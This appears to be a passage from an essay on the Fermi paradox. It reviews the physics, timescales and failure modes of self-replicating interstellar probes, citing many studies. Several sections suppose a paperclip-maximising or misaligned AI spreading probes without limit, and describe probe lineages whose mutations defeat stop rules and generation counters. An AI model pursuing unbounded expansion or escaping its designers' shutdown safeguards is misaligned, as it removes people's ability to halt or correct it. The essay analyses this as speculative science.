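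The result holds even if some of the estimates are far off. If the replicator were nearly seventeen million times heavier than the assumed 30 grams, the launch time would still be short by astronomical standards. The result is much more sensitive to the exhaust speed and the amount of dust, because both appear in exponents. If the fusion exhaust were half as fast, the 15-tonne probe would weigh about six million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg call these the weakest parts of the design, and say that ten times as much coarse dust would make it hard to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

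The paper's treatment of dust also assumes that each probe can be packed into a cross-section of one square centimetre for the flight. At the density of water, a 15-tonne probe would then be a rod 150 kilometres long. A cross-section ten times larger would raise the number of probes needed for one expected arrival to its tenth power. Even for antimatter probes, the paper's figures imply only about a 73 per cent chance that at least one of forty reaches the most distant targets.

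These problems matter much less within a single galaxy, where distances are shorter and a billion launches are unnecessary because the first few probes to arrive can make copies that spread to the other stars. With a coilgun and a braking rocket like those above, delivering a 30-gram replicator at 0.1*c* would take about as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in twelve hours, before losses in the launcher. Delivering 500 tonnes would take somewhat more energy than the world now uses in a year, which could still be supplied without dismantling a planet.

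### Slingshots and pulsars

In some proposals, the probe takes its energy from moving or spinning stars instead. In a gravitational slingshot, a probe swings around a star and leaves in a different direction. Its speed relative to the star is the same before and after, but because the star is moving through the galaxy, the probe can leave faster relative to the galaxy. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, give the change in velocity as 2*u* sin(δ/2), where *u* is the probe's speed relative to the star and δ is the angle its path bends by.

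The angle shrinks quickly as the probe gets faster. A probe travelling at 0.1*c*, or 30,000 kilometres per second, would change its velocity by only about 13 kilometres per second if it skimmed the surface of a star like the Sun. Slingshots are therefore useful for slow probes, and in Nicholson and Forgan's simulations they shortened the time needed to explore a region of stars. But the simulated probes never stopped when using slingshots. They gathered the material for their copies from the gas between stars and always knew where every other probe was going. A probe that had to stop and mine an asteroid would lose the speed it had gained.

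A pulsar, a rapidly spinning neutron star with an extremely strong magnetic field, could supply far more energy. Osmanov (2026), in *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes*, proposes giving tiny probes an electric charge and releasing them near one. The charge ties each probe to a magnetic field line. As the field turns with the star, the probe slides outwards along the line, like a bead on a spinning rod, until the field can no longer hold it. Osmanov calculates that pulsars spinning hundreds of times a second could accelerate the smallest probes to a Lorentz factor of about 25, or more than 99.9 per cent of the speed of light. Ordinary pulsars, which turn about once a second or more slowly, could still accelerate probes to at least 0.04*c*.

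Osmanov's probes are between 10 and 1,000 nanometres in radius, and a typical one weighs about as much as a bacterium. Each is a hollow shell assumed to be as strong as graphene, since a weaker one would burst under its own charge. Osmanov accepts that the smallest could do only simple tasks. He leaves out self-replication and proposes no way to stop the probes. Pulsars might make good launchers for anyone who already had a microbe-sized replicator and a magnetic sail to match, but they do little to solve the problems of replication and stopping.

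### Breakthrough Starshot

The one well-publicised attempt to develop an interstellar launcher was Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, the plan was for lasers with a combined power of 100 gigawatts to push a craft weighing a few grams to 0.2*c*. The craft would fly past Alpha Centauri about twenty years later.

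The project is on hold, according to an email from its executive director quoted in Scientific American. The magazine also reports that researchers received far less money than was promised. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose work inspired the plan, says his group received under $200,000 over eight years. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026), Benford, who led the project's sail team, disputes that it failed. He says the project paused in 2024 after completing a first phase, which he estimates cost $25 million, and that this phase found credible solutions to the main problems. These solutions are still mostly on paper, and the final report was unpublished when he wrote in March 2026.

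The laser array is the part furthest from existing technology. Benford puts the design about five orders of magnitude beyond present lasers in size and power, and Space Daily's *At the space shuttle's orbital speed of roughly 28,000 kilometres per hour* (September 2026) still described it as unbuilt. Work on sails has gone further. The Brighter Side of News' *Interstellar travel faces steep hurdles* reports that in 2025 a Caltech team measured the push of a laser on a sail 40 micrometres across, while researchers at Brown and Delft made a reflector 60 millimetres across. Universe Today's *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* reports that Cornell engineers released small sails from the International Space Station in December 2025, mainly to test how they unfold.

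Even if Starshot succeeded completely, it would only partly support the second premise of the single-probe argument. It would show that a few grams can cross between stars at 0.2*c*, but the craft has no way to slow down and carries nothing that could build a copy.

### How slow a probe can be

The wider argument would still work with probes much slower than 0.2*c*. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and ten billion years old. Ignoring stops to build copies, probes would cross it in a million years at 0.1*c*, ten million at 0.01*c* and a hundred million at 0.001*c*. At 0.0001*c*, the crossing would take a billion years, a tenth of the galaxy's age.

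That is about the slowest speed at which the argument still works comfortably. Nicholson and Forgan's probes start at 0.00003*c*, which they give as roughly the speed of Voyager 1, although Voyager 1 is moving nearly twice as fast. At 0.00003*c*, crossing the galaxy takes 3.3 billion years. If probes had to come from the far side, the silence would be evidence only about civilisations that launched them at least that long ago. Slower speeds weaken the argument gradually by reducing the number of civilisations it covers.

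At 0.0001*c*, or 30 kilometres per second, most of the problems in this section become small. The Earth orbits the Sun at about this speed, so dust would hit a probe no harder than it hits many spacecraft now. Ion engines like the one on NASA's Deep Space 1 expel propellant at about the same speed, and a probe using one could start and stop with a mass ratio of 7.4 if it still had power on arrival. A non-profit group already proposes to use such an engine to send a probe of about 100 kilograms past Alpha Centauri without stopping. Digitec's *Fermi Explorer aims to launch its first probe to Alpha Centauri* puts the journey at 79,800 years. At 30 kilometres per second, a hop of five light-years takes 50,000 years, and the hardest requirement is that the probe still works when it arrives.

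## How long one probe's descendants need to reach every star in the galaxy

A probe flying nonstop at 0.1*c* would cross the galaxy in a million years. Self-replicating probes would take longer, because each probe must stop to mine, build a factory and assemble its copies before the copies can fly on. The third premise of the single-probe argument holds only if the total time, including stops, is still short compared with the galaxy's age.

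### The speed of the expansion front

The expansion front is the moving outer edge of the region that the probe's descendants have reached. Let *d* be the distance between one stop and the next, *v* the speed of a probe in flight, and *T* the replication delay, which is the time a probe spends at a star before its copies depart. Each hop moves the front outwards by *d* and takes *d*/*v* years of flight plus *T* years of building, so the front advances at

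*v*<sub>front</sub> = *d* / (*d*/*v* + *T*)

Suppose the probes travel 10 light-years per hop at 0.1*c* and need 500 years to copy themselves after each one. Each hop then takes 600 years, including 100 years of flight. In the worst case, the first probe starts at one edge of the galaxy and its descendants must cross 100,000 light-years, which takes 10,000 hops, or 6 million years. If the probes fly at only 0.01*c* and need 10,000 years to copy themselves, each hop takes 11,000 years and the crossing takes 110 million. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, so these crossings take 0.06 per cent and 1.1 per cent of its age.

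| Hop | Probe speed | Replication delay | Time per hop | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 0.1*c* | 500 years | 600 years | 6 million years |
| 10 light-years | 0.1*c* | 1,000 years | 1,100 years | 11 million years |
| 10 light-years | 0.01*c* | 10,000 years | 11,000 years | 110 million years |
| 100 light-years | 0.01*c* | 1,000 years | 11,000 years | 11 million years |
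| 10 light-years | 0.0001*c* | 10,000 years | 110,000 years | 1.1 billion years |

A 1,000-year delay is roughly how long Freitas's REPRO would take to launch its first copy. The bottom row is for a probe moving at only 30 kilometres per second.

In the 6-million-year crossing, the probes spend five-sixths of their time building, so faster engines make little difference. Doubling the speed to 0.2*c* saves only half a million years, while halving the building time saves 2.5 million. For the crossing to last as long as the galaxy has existed, each 10-light-year hop would have to take a million years. Slow factories could therefore explain the silence only if they took nearly that long to produce their first copy.

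Real stars are scattered at uneven distances. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, allow for this by assuming that the next star lies at a random point within the probe's range, so that an average trip covers three-quarters of that range. Shorter trips mean more stops per light-year, so if 10 light-years is the probe's range and not the length of every trip, their formula raises the 6 million years to about 7.7 million and the 110 million to about 144 million.

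### Why distance takes longer than copying

If the number of probes doubles with every generation, 37 generations turn one probe into 137 billion, more than one for every star in a galaxy of a hundred billion. Those 37 generations take about 22,000 years at 600 years each, or about 400,000 years at 11,000 years each.

After 37 hops of 10 light-years, the farthest probes would be only 370 light-years from home, so they could not have spread across the galaxy. At the density of stars near the Sun, which Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues put at about 0.0023 per cubic light-year, a sphere of that radius holds about half a million stars. If the number of probes had doubled with every hop, there would be about 280,000 probes for each of those stars.

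Doubling therefore has to stop early for most of the lineage, because only the probes near the front still have unvisited stars to reach. From then on, the number of stars reached grows with the volume inside the front. Barlow points out that this number grows with the cube of time at first, and with the square once the front spans the galactic disc's thickness of about 1,000 light-years and can spread only sideways. He also notes that each factory needs to launch fewer probes as the front gets bigger and flatter.

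A probe that makes two copies at each stop has little advantage over one that makes a single copy, and replicators that multiply poorly can still fill the galaxy in the time available. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculate that a lineage would fail to fill it within ten billion years only if each doubling took more than 270 million years.

### Models with and without copying

Hart estimated that ships travelling at 0.1*c* could spread through the galaxy in 650,000 to two million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The lower figure leaves no time for stops, since crossing 65,000 light-years at that speed takes 650,000 years. The upper figure allows each stop to last about twice as long as the flight before it, which is still a short time for settlers starting on a bare planet. Tipler estimated 4 million to 300 million years, depending on the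 speed of the probes, according to Bjørk's *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* (2007). His range implies a front moving at between 0.025*c* and about 0.0003*c*, and both worked cases above fall within it.

Bjørk simulated how long exploration would take with probes that cannot copy themselves. A host probe flies to a distant star and releases eight smaller probes. These fly past the 40,000 nearest stars at 0.1*c*, each always heading for the closest star that none of them has visited, then return to the host, which moves on to another region. Eight hosts took 292 million years to cover about 4 per cent of the part of the galaxy that Bjørk considered habitable, and 200 hosts took 15 million years to cover the same share.

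Exploration was slow because each probe had so many stars to visit. Four per cent is 400 million stars, so each of the 64 small probes had to visit more than six million, one after another. Bjørk suggested that this slowness might be why nobody has found us yet, but he accepted that self-replicating probes would be much faster. His result can explain why a galaxy with many civilizations seems silent only if none of them ever builds such a probe.

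A single probe that does not copy itself would take far longer. Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching (2012), in *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales*, simulated one visiting a million stars at about the speed of Voyager 1. It took 45 billion years on its own engines and 400 million years with gravitational slingshots. Scaled up to the whole galaxy, the times range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> years. Forgan and colleagues concluded that exploring the galaxy in any reasonable time requires either many probes or faster-than-light travel.

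A sufficiently rich and determined civilisation could explore the galaxy without self-replicating probes. The same paper estimates that a hundred billion craft like Voyager, all built at home, could do it in about a billion years. The world's car factories make about fifty million vehicles a year, and at that rate the fleet would take two thousand years to build. Replication would save the senders this expense.

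Nicholson and Forgan then let the probes copy themselves. In a box of 200,000 stars, this cut the time for probes on powered flight from about ten billion years to between five and ten million. With slingshots, the time fell from a hundred million years to about one million. Copying made much more difference than the choice of route. They extrapolated from how the times grew with the number of stars, and estimated that the whole galaxy would take roughly 100 million years with powered flight and 10 million with slingshots.

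The estimate for powered probes is too low. Those probes never exceed 0.00003*c*, so in 100 million years they could travel only 3,000 light-years. The extrapolation is based on the number of stars and ignores the galaxy's wide, flat shape, and the simulated region is about twelve times as dense with stars as the Sun's neighborhood. The estimate for slingshot probes is barely possible, because they gradually accelerate to around 0.01*c*. Neither estimate includes the time probes take to replicate.

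In the simulation, reaching the last 1 per cent of stars added about 40 per cent to the time for probes using powered flight and nearly tripled it for those using slingshots. Nicholson and Forgan traced this to the rule for assigning targets. The first probe to become free claimed the next unvisited star, and no other probe would go there, even if it was much closer. A better rule would remove most of the delay. The delay makes little difference to the single-probe argument unless the Sun is among the last few stars reached.

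Barlow's scheme avoids such clashes by having the probes coordinate by radio. The first wave goes to between ten and a hundred stars within about 20 light-years of home. Each probe then builds a factory that sends out at least a thousand more probes. Together, these are enough to reach all of the roughly 15,000 stars within 100 light-years. Later factories repeat the process in hops of up to 100 light-years. With a speed of 0.01*c* and a delay of 1,000 years per hop, a full hop takes 11,000 years, and the front moves at ten-elevenths of the probes' speed. Barlow gives the total time as around ten million years.

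This crossing time is a tenth of the 110 million years needed for 10-light-year hops with 10,000-year delays at the same speed. Lengthening the hops to 100 light-years or shortening the delay to 1,000 years would alone cut the crossing to 20 million years. On the longer hops, each probe has to survive 10,000 years in flight, and Barlow assumes that at least nine in ten would.

All these times are short compared with the head start that other civilisations could have had. Forgan and colleagues cite an estimate that the median rocky planet is about a billion years older than the Earth. Even at 110 million years per crossing, probes from a planet that much older could have crossed the galaxy nine times. At that slower pace, though, probes launched from the far side within the last 110 million years would not have reached us yet.

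### Gaps between stars, and stars that move

A front can stall if no new usable star is within range. To work out when this happens, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues scattered points at random through a box, joined every pair that a probe could travel between, and counted how many points were reachable from a typical start. Below a certain density the points form small, separate groups, but above it nearly all of them belong to one network, so one probe's descendants can reach almost every usable star. The change is complete when the average distance to the fourth-nearest usable star equals the probe's range.

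The condition is *f*ρ*d*<sup>3</sup> > 0.88, where ρ is the density of stars, *f* is the fraction of them that a probe or settler can use, and *d* is the range. Near the Sun, a range of about 7.3 light-years is enough if every star is usable. A probe with a range of 10 light-years needs 38 per cent of stars to be usable, and one with Barlow's range of 100 light-years needs only about one in 2,600. Stars are sparser in the outer galaxy, so probes there would need a longer range.

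Even below the threshold, the front doesn't stop permanently, because stars move. Those near the Sun drift past one another at about 30 kilometres per second, or one light-year every 10,000 years. If only 3 per cent of stars are usable and probes have a range of 10 light-years, a settled star comes within reach of another usable one about every 460,000 years, and probes can launch then. The fastest stars, moving at around 100 kilometres per second, carry the settlement across the galaxy in about 300 million years.

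Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues treat 300 million years as an upper limit on the time needed to cross the galaxy, whatever the speed or range of the ships and however few stars are usable. At Voyager-like speeds, probes would take 3.3 billion years to cross a galaxy of motionless stars, but drifting stars would carry them across in a tenth of that time. If every star were usable, encounters would be too rare for the probes to fill the galaxy in ten billion years only if their range were less than 0.071 light-years. Near the Sun, the only neighbouring stars that close together are those that orbit each other.

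The limit is an order-of-magnitude estimate. It uses one typical stellar speed for the whole galaxy and leaves out the galaxy's rotation, which the authors expect would mix the stars faster. It also requires each settlement to stay able to launch for the hundreds of thousands of years it waits for a star to pass nearby, which is much harder for a machine than building for a thousand years.

### Settlers who spread slowly or stop

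Sagan and Newman argued that civilisations would refuse to build replicators at all, and also used a mathematical model to argue that settlement would be slow. They modelled settlement as diffusion, the process by which ink spreads through still water. Settlers leave a planet only once it is well populated, so population growth limits how fast the front can advance. In the simplest equation of this kind, the front's speed is 2√(*rD*), where *r* is the rate of population growth and *D* measures how readily people move, so reducing the growth rate to a hundredth reduces the speed to a tenth if *D* stays the same.

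Sagan and Newman argued that a civilisation must keep its growth low to last, and that one with low growth will rarely settle new worlds. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues report that, at the growth rates Sagan and Newman considered reasonable, the time to populate the galaxy could approach or exceed the galaxy's age. Sagan and Newman also thought the urge to colonise would pass. They calculated that if it lasted less than three million years, the Earth would probably have remained untouched.

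The result depends heavily on the growth rate. In 1978 Eric Jones ran a simulation, also driven by population growth, in which the front moved at 6 per cent of the ships' speed. With ships at 0.1*c*, it would cross the galaxy in about 17 million years. A more basic objection is that emigration does little to relieve crowding. A planet of ten billion people growing at 1 per cent a year would have to send away a hundred million people annually to keep its population constant, so it is hard to see why full planets would be the ones to launch starships.

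Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, proposed how the front could leave gaps even where settlement is quick. He assumed that ships have a maximum range, that every colony develops its own culture, and that a colony founds others only with some probability *P*. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" XV* connects his argument to relativity, which limits how far a civilisation can extend itself. A home planet can hardly make its colonies keep expanding when its orders take decades to arrive.

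This is a problem in percolation theory, the mathematics of how connected paths form through a random medium, such as water through porous rock. If *P* is below a critical value, *P*<sub>c</sub>, colonies that never launch eventually surround the ones that do, and settlement always ends after a finite number of worlds. On a simple cubic grid, where each colony has six neighbours, *P*<sub>c</sub> is about 0.31. If *P* is a little above *P*<sub>c</sub>, settlement can go on for ever but leaves large empty regions, and the Earth could be in one. *P* might be low for a biological reason, according to the magazine Reactor, because a colony descended from a few founders would be so genetically uniform that a single disease could threaten everyone.

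Landis's proposal avoids Hart's objection to universal motives, since some colonies keep expanding and others give up. But it requires the colonies that give up to do so permanently, and their descendants could change their minds at any time over millions of years. Landis's model also treats the stars as stationary. In the real galaxy, inhabited stars would drift into the empty regions, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues argue that a model without this motion can't show that such regions last.

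Other models don't always produce large gaps either. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes a set of simulations, each covering 250,000 years of expansion, in which the widest empty region inside the settled volume was about 30 light-years across. A planet in the middle of that region would be about 15 light-years from the nearest settlers, so radio signals could have made the round trip several times since people began broadcasting.

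Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues offer a better-supported version of the same idea, in which settlements die out and others later replace them. If a settlement lasts *T*<sub>s</sub> years on average and founds a new one every *T*<sub>l</sub> years when empty worlds are plentiful, the occupied share of usable worlds levels off at 1 − *T*<sub>l</sub>/*T*<sub>s</sub>. Settlements that last a million years and found a new one every half a million would occupy half the usable worlds at any time. Empty worlds tend to cluster, because settlements that die out are usually replaced only if they have neighbours.

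The paper then estimates the chance that the Earth went a million years without a visit, assuming that no obvious trace of an older visit would remain in the ground. If 3 per cent of worlds are usable and settlements last a million years, the chance is about 10 per cent. In one simulation, where a few clusters of settlements survived among large empty regions, it was about 89 per cent. Such a galaxy would be inhabited but would look much like ours does from here. The explanation is weaker if traces last longer than a million years, because the Earth must then have escaped settlement for longer.

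### Whether the same limits apply to machines

These objections concern people, or something like them, looking for good places to live. Kipping distinguishes their expansion from the "indifferent, machine-like expansion" of self-replicating probes. His example is that a world can look habitable and still be unfit for settlers, which Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call the Aurora effect, after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson. Kipping thinks this effect is "plausibly muted" for machines. A probe that builds from asteroids and comets doesn't need breathable air, and poisonous local microbes wouldn't harm it.

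Kipping makes the point in passing and does not model it, but the connectivity threshold gives a way to check it. Settlers with a range of 10 light-years need 38 per cent of worlds to be habitable to form a connected network, so those who can live on only 3 per cent fall far short. Probes with the same range could skip nearly two-thirds of all stars and still reach almost everywhere. Some systems may lack the metals or energy that a particular design needs, but such systems would have to be very common to halt the front. A range of 20 light-years would lower the required share of usable systems to about 5 per cent.

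Sagan and Newman's diffusion model applies even less well to probes. A probe can launch before its planet fills up, so its closest equivalent to a population growth rate is its replication delay. With hops of 10 light-years, that delay would have to approach a million years for the crossing to take as long as the galaxy has existed.

Estimating Landis's *P* takes more care, because a machine could also be built to stop. Barlow would have his probes ask Earth every hundred years whether to continue, and abandon the project if a thousand years passed without approval. Under that rule, the front would not long outlive the people who launched it. A paperclip maximiser would have no motive to include such a rule. Its copies would all run the same program and have the same use for more matter, so *P* would start close to 1 and stay there as long as the program was copied accurately. Identical machines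 would lack the cultural differences that make Landis's colonies vary.

A low *P* would matter less if each factory launched many probes. Barlow notes that percolation on a grid is a poor model for factories that each send out many more than five or six. Suppose only one factory in a thousand ever launches anything, but each one that does aims probes at every star within 100 light-years. A typical star has 15,000 others in that range. If all of them had factories and each failed independently, the chance that none would launch is 0.999<sup>15,000</sup>, or about three in ten million.

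Range and lifetime are the assumptions that do apply to machines, since a probe can wear out in flight or at its destination. A factory that breaks down after its copies have left does not slow the front. The front stops if too many probes fail before then, because a lineage dies out when each probe leaves fewer than one working successor on average, even if every probe was trying to fill the galaxy.

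## Copying errors, breakdowns and hostile probes

To fill the galaxy, one probe's descendants would have to make about a hundred billion copies. With hops of 10 light-years, the longest line of descent would be 10,000 generations. Some copies might not work, some might work but have a different goal from their parents, and some might work perfectly until something destroyed them. These problems would keep the galaxy empty only if they stopped the whole lineage.

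### Copies that do not work

A lineage eventually dies out if each working probe leaves, on average, no more than one working successor. If the average is higher, the lineage may still die out early through bad luck, but otherwise it keeps growing.

Suppose each working probe builds two copies, and each copy works with probability 0.7, independently of the other. The average is then 1.4. Let *x* be the probability that a line started by one working probe eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the two copies must either fail, with probability 0.3, or work and start a line that itself dies out, with probability 0.7*x*. This gives

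*x* = (0.3 + 0.7*x*)²

The solutions are 1 and about 0.18. The smaller one applies whenever the average is above one, so the line has about an 18 per cent chance of dying out. Most of that risk comes in the first few generations. Once there are ten working probes, all ten of their lines would have to fail, and the chance of that is about four in a hundred million. Tipler's three launches would reduce the risk from 18 per cent to 0.6 per cent if all three probes arrived in working order.

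A lineage in which each probe makes two copies will eventually die out if fewer than half of the copies work. Barlow's factories each launch at least a thousand probes, so only slightly more than one in a thousand would need to work. Ellery, citing Ashworth's *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (2022), says the expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

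### Error catastrophe

The branching calculation assumes that a copy in the thousandth generation is as likely to work as one in the first. Kowald argues that later copies would be less likely to work, because machines with small defects build machines with larger ones.

He took the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes sometimes make mistakes when they build the proteins for new ribosomes. If their accuracy is below a certain threshold, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until the cell can no longer produce working proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. If accuracy is above the threshold, as it normally is in living cells, the error rate settles at a steady level.

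A probe could pass faults on to its copies even if its computer held a perfect blueprint. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of a badly built robot arm that tends to build the same fault into other arms.

Kowald illustrates the effect with what he calls a toy model. A probe's functional status after *n* generations is *S* = *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *q* is the share of function that each copy keeps. The time needed to build the next copy is

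*T* = *k* / (*S* − *S*<sub>d</sub>)

where *k* sets the overall speed and *S*<sub>d</sub> is the level at which copying stops altogether. Kowald assumes that each copy loses 5 per cent of its function, that copying stops at 10 per cent, and that the first copy takes 500 years. The probes fly at 0.01*c* between stars 5 light-years apart. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. Copying fails after 45 generations, so the probes never get beyond 225 light-years. At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere of that radius holds about 110,000 stars, or roughly one in a million of those in the galaxy.

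The limit depends on the 5 per cent loss, which Kowald chose for illustration. In the same model, probes could cross the galaxy in 5-light-year hops if each copy lost no more than about 0.01 per cent of its function. With Barlow's 100-light-year hops, each copy could lose up to about 0.2 per cent. Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle avoid the catastrophe entirely, as cells do, but his main claim is that nobody would pay them to do it.

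Kowald reasons that a civilisation would send probes for scientific discovery and for early warning of attack, and that both matter less as the distance grows. Even without copying errors, his probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. He guesses that intelligent beings live a few thousand years at most, even if they have abolished ageing. They would therefore care more about quick results nearby than about probes that can copy themselves indefinitely. Strict quality control also slows copying, because the factory rejects more parts and has to build more inspection equipment. The designers would therefore settle for an accuracy below the threshold needed for indefinite copying.

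This is plausible for many civilisations, but Hart's objection to sociological explanations applies here too. Kowald says his assumptions, finite lifespans and finite resources, hold everywhere. Even if they do, someone could still spend resources on something that will outlast them.

The economic premise is even less convincing for an AI that wants unlimited spread. Software has no natural lifespan, and a paperclip maximiser with accurate probes could have a hundred billion stars instead of 110,000. Even if quality control made copying ten times slower, so that each 5-light-year hop took 5,500 years, the probes would cross the galaxy in 110 million years, about 1 per cent of its age. The AI would have good reason to accept that delay unless it placed very little value on distant rewards.

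It would also need a way to keep the copies accurate. In response to Kowald, Ellery proposes protecting the blueprint with several layers of error-correcting code and the hardware with precise measurement and calibration. The codes alone would not be enough, because the errors Kowald describes arise without any change to the blueprint. Calibration can deal with them if the standard comes from outside the parent machine. For example, a probe can measure length against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star, so it doesn't inherit errors from its parent's ruler.

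No one has shown that calibration could keep a whole factory accurate for thousands of generations. But the factory can make some bad parts as long as it inspects every part and scraps the bad ones. Errors then cause occasional failures instead of building up over generations, and a lineage can survive those failures if each probe makes more than one working copy on average.

### Copies with a different goal

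A fault that changes a probe's goal but leaves the probe working could pass to all its descendants, and it is harder to recognise than a fault that stops the probe from starting.

Let ε be the probability that a copy contains an error that changes its goal and escapes every check. Among *N* copies, the expected number of new such errors is ε*N*, and the chance of none is about e<sup>−ε*N*</sup>. For a hundred billion copies, an ε of one in a billion gives about 100 such errors, so at least one is practically certain. An ε of one in a hundred billion gives one on average and a 37 per cent chance of none. For the chance of at least one error to be about 1 in 10,000, ε would have to be one in a million billion, or 10<sup>−15</sup>.

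Computers can store data this reliably. Ellery and Eiben write in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in a billion. By itself, that rate would be far too high, because if a probe's software took up a trillion bits, each copy would contain about a thousand errors.

One remedy is to store five copies of the software and take a majority vote on every bit. A bit is then wrong only if at least three of the five copies have it wrong, which has a probability of about 10<sup>−26</sup> if errors are independent. Across a hundred billion probes with a trillion bits each, the expected number of wrong bits is 0.001. Ellery and Eiben suggest combining five copies with error-correcting codes. These codes add check bits that let a computer find and repair damage, and they use less memory than full copies. The error rate falls exponentially with the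 resources devoted to this protection, so doubling them could reduce the rate from 10<sup>−15</sup> to 10<sup>−30</sup>.

The weak point is the assumption that the five versions fail independently. A burst of radiation might damage all five at once, or the circuit that counts the votes might fail. The probe would also have to keep checking and repairing its memory throughout the flight, since damage could build up over thousands of years.

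Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that a hundred billion copies of a probe is a small number by biological standards. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. He concludes that the risk of a cancer-like failure across a whole galaxy of probes should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, before allowing for any advantage from better engineering.

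This compares the total number of copies but ignores how many are made in succession. According to Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, human cells can divide only about fifty times in a row, whereas a line of probes might need thousands of successive copies. Bacteria are a closer match because they can keep dividing indefinitely with continuous repair. They show that a lineage can keep working, but they have also changed a great deal over time.

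Error correction wouldn't stop an intelligent probe from changing its goal as it learned. Ellery and Eiben would prevent this in their lunar machines by fixing the connection strengths in the neural networks before use, but they admit this conflicts with the need to adjust each network for small differences in manufacture. A probe that couldn't learn might also cope badly with an unfamiliar planetary system. If probes could learn, those at many different stars might reinterpret their instructions in similar ways, and the formula for independent errors would not apply.

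However, changed goals would help to explain the silence only if they made probes stop spreading. A probe that stops copying itself leaves no descendants to inherit the change, and its neighbours can send replacements to the stars it would have reached. Changes that make a probe copy itself faster, or ignore an instruction to stop, are passed on to more descendants. Over many generations, selection favours whatever keeps a lineage spreading, even if the probes no longer do anything their makers wanted.

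Safeguards against unlimited growth are therefore especially vulnerable. Ellery considers limiting each machine to a fixed number of generations with a counter modelled on telomeres, the chromosome caps that shorten when a cell divides. But most tumours switch on an enzyme that rebuilds these caps, and he concludes that counters in machines would be vulnerable to similar runaway growth. If one probe in a billion lost its counter, its descendants would keep replicating after the others had stopped.

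Wiley found a similar effect when he modified Landis's model, in which colonies that never launch can surround those that do. He gave every colony a 1 per cent chance per time step of switching from one type to the other. Settlement that would otherwise have stopped filled the whole simulated region, because colonies on the edge sometimes switched back to launching.

Designers could avoid selection by extending Tipler's safeguard so that every mutation is fatal. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum, a number calculated from the software that changes if the software does, might be enough to keep an altered copy from starting up. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, von Neumann's design could withstand some mutations because he wanted to know how machines might evolve greater complexity. A designer who wanted the probes' goal to stay fixed would instead make sure that no mutated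 copy worked. The lineage would lose a few probes, but the rest would keep the original goal.

Either way, the lineage probably keeps spreading, but selection might not preserve the traits that made it visible. A paperclip maximiser's descendants might evolve into small, fast machines that build little except more probes, and these could be harder to see than a galaxy full of paperclip factories.

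### Deadly probes

In 1983 the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin described the possibility of "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that destroy any civilisation that reveals itself, for instance by radio. The idea was already familiar from science fiction. Fred Saberhagen's stories about berserker machines began in 1963, according to the introduction to Marinko (2026), *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*.

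Someone might build such machines out of fear. Ellery compares first contact to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which neither side knows what the other will do. Each side then does best by striking first. The machines might also start out as explorers and become dangerous through a copying error.

Deadly probes could explain why no other civilisation is broadcasting, and they might also destroy a rival's probes. But to do this throughout the galaxy, they would have to be near almost every star, which would mean that somebody's probes had spread and we had failed to notice them. If a misaligned AI had launched them, it would have caused the silence, so the silence would not be evidence that such AIs are rare.

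The Earth's survival counts against this explanation. People have been sending out radio signals for about a century, which is long enough for a deadly probe in the solar system to have responded. A probe at another star might not have had time to get here. Travelling at 0.1*c*, it could have picked up the first signals and reached us by now only if it started within about nine light-years.

### Probes that eat other probes

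Probes are made of refined metal and finished components, so a mutant probe might get materials more easily by dismantling other probes than by mining asteroids. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators could keep the number of probes down.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. He simulated 500 stars linked in a network, with probes of both kinds travelling between them. Leaving out travel, the equations for each star are

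d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *dRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *eRP* − *mP*

*R* is the number of ordinary probes and *P* the number of predators. Ordinary probes multiply at rate *b* until they approach *K*, the number that the star's resources can support. Predators destroy them at a rate set by *d*, multiply by eating them at a rate set by *e*, and die off at rate *m*.

In Forgan's basic run, each star could support 20,000 ordinary probes. Predation kept their population 95 per cent below that limit, at about 1,000 per star, alongside 430 predators. When probes travelled between stars much less often, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but the final numbers were similar. When Forgan varied the growth rate from star to star, the populations kept rising and falling without dying out. He concluded that predation is "in effect not a solution at all".

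These numbers depend on rates that nobody can measure. If predators were a thousand times better at catching probes and turning them into more predators, the same equations would settle at about one ordinary probe and less than one predator per star. With so few machines, either kind could die out by chance, which the equations don't include. A galaxy with one probe per star might also look empty from Earth.

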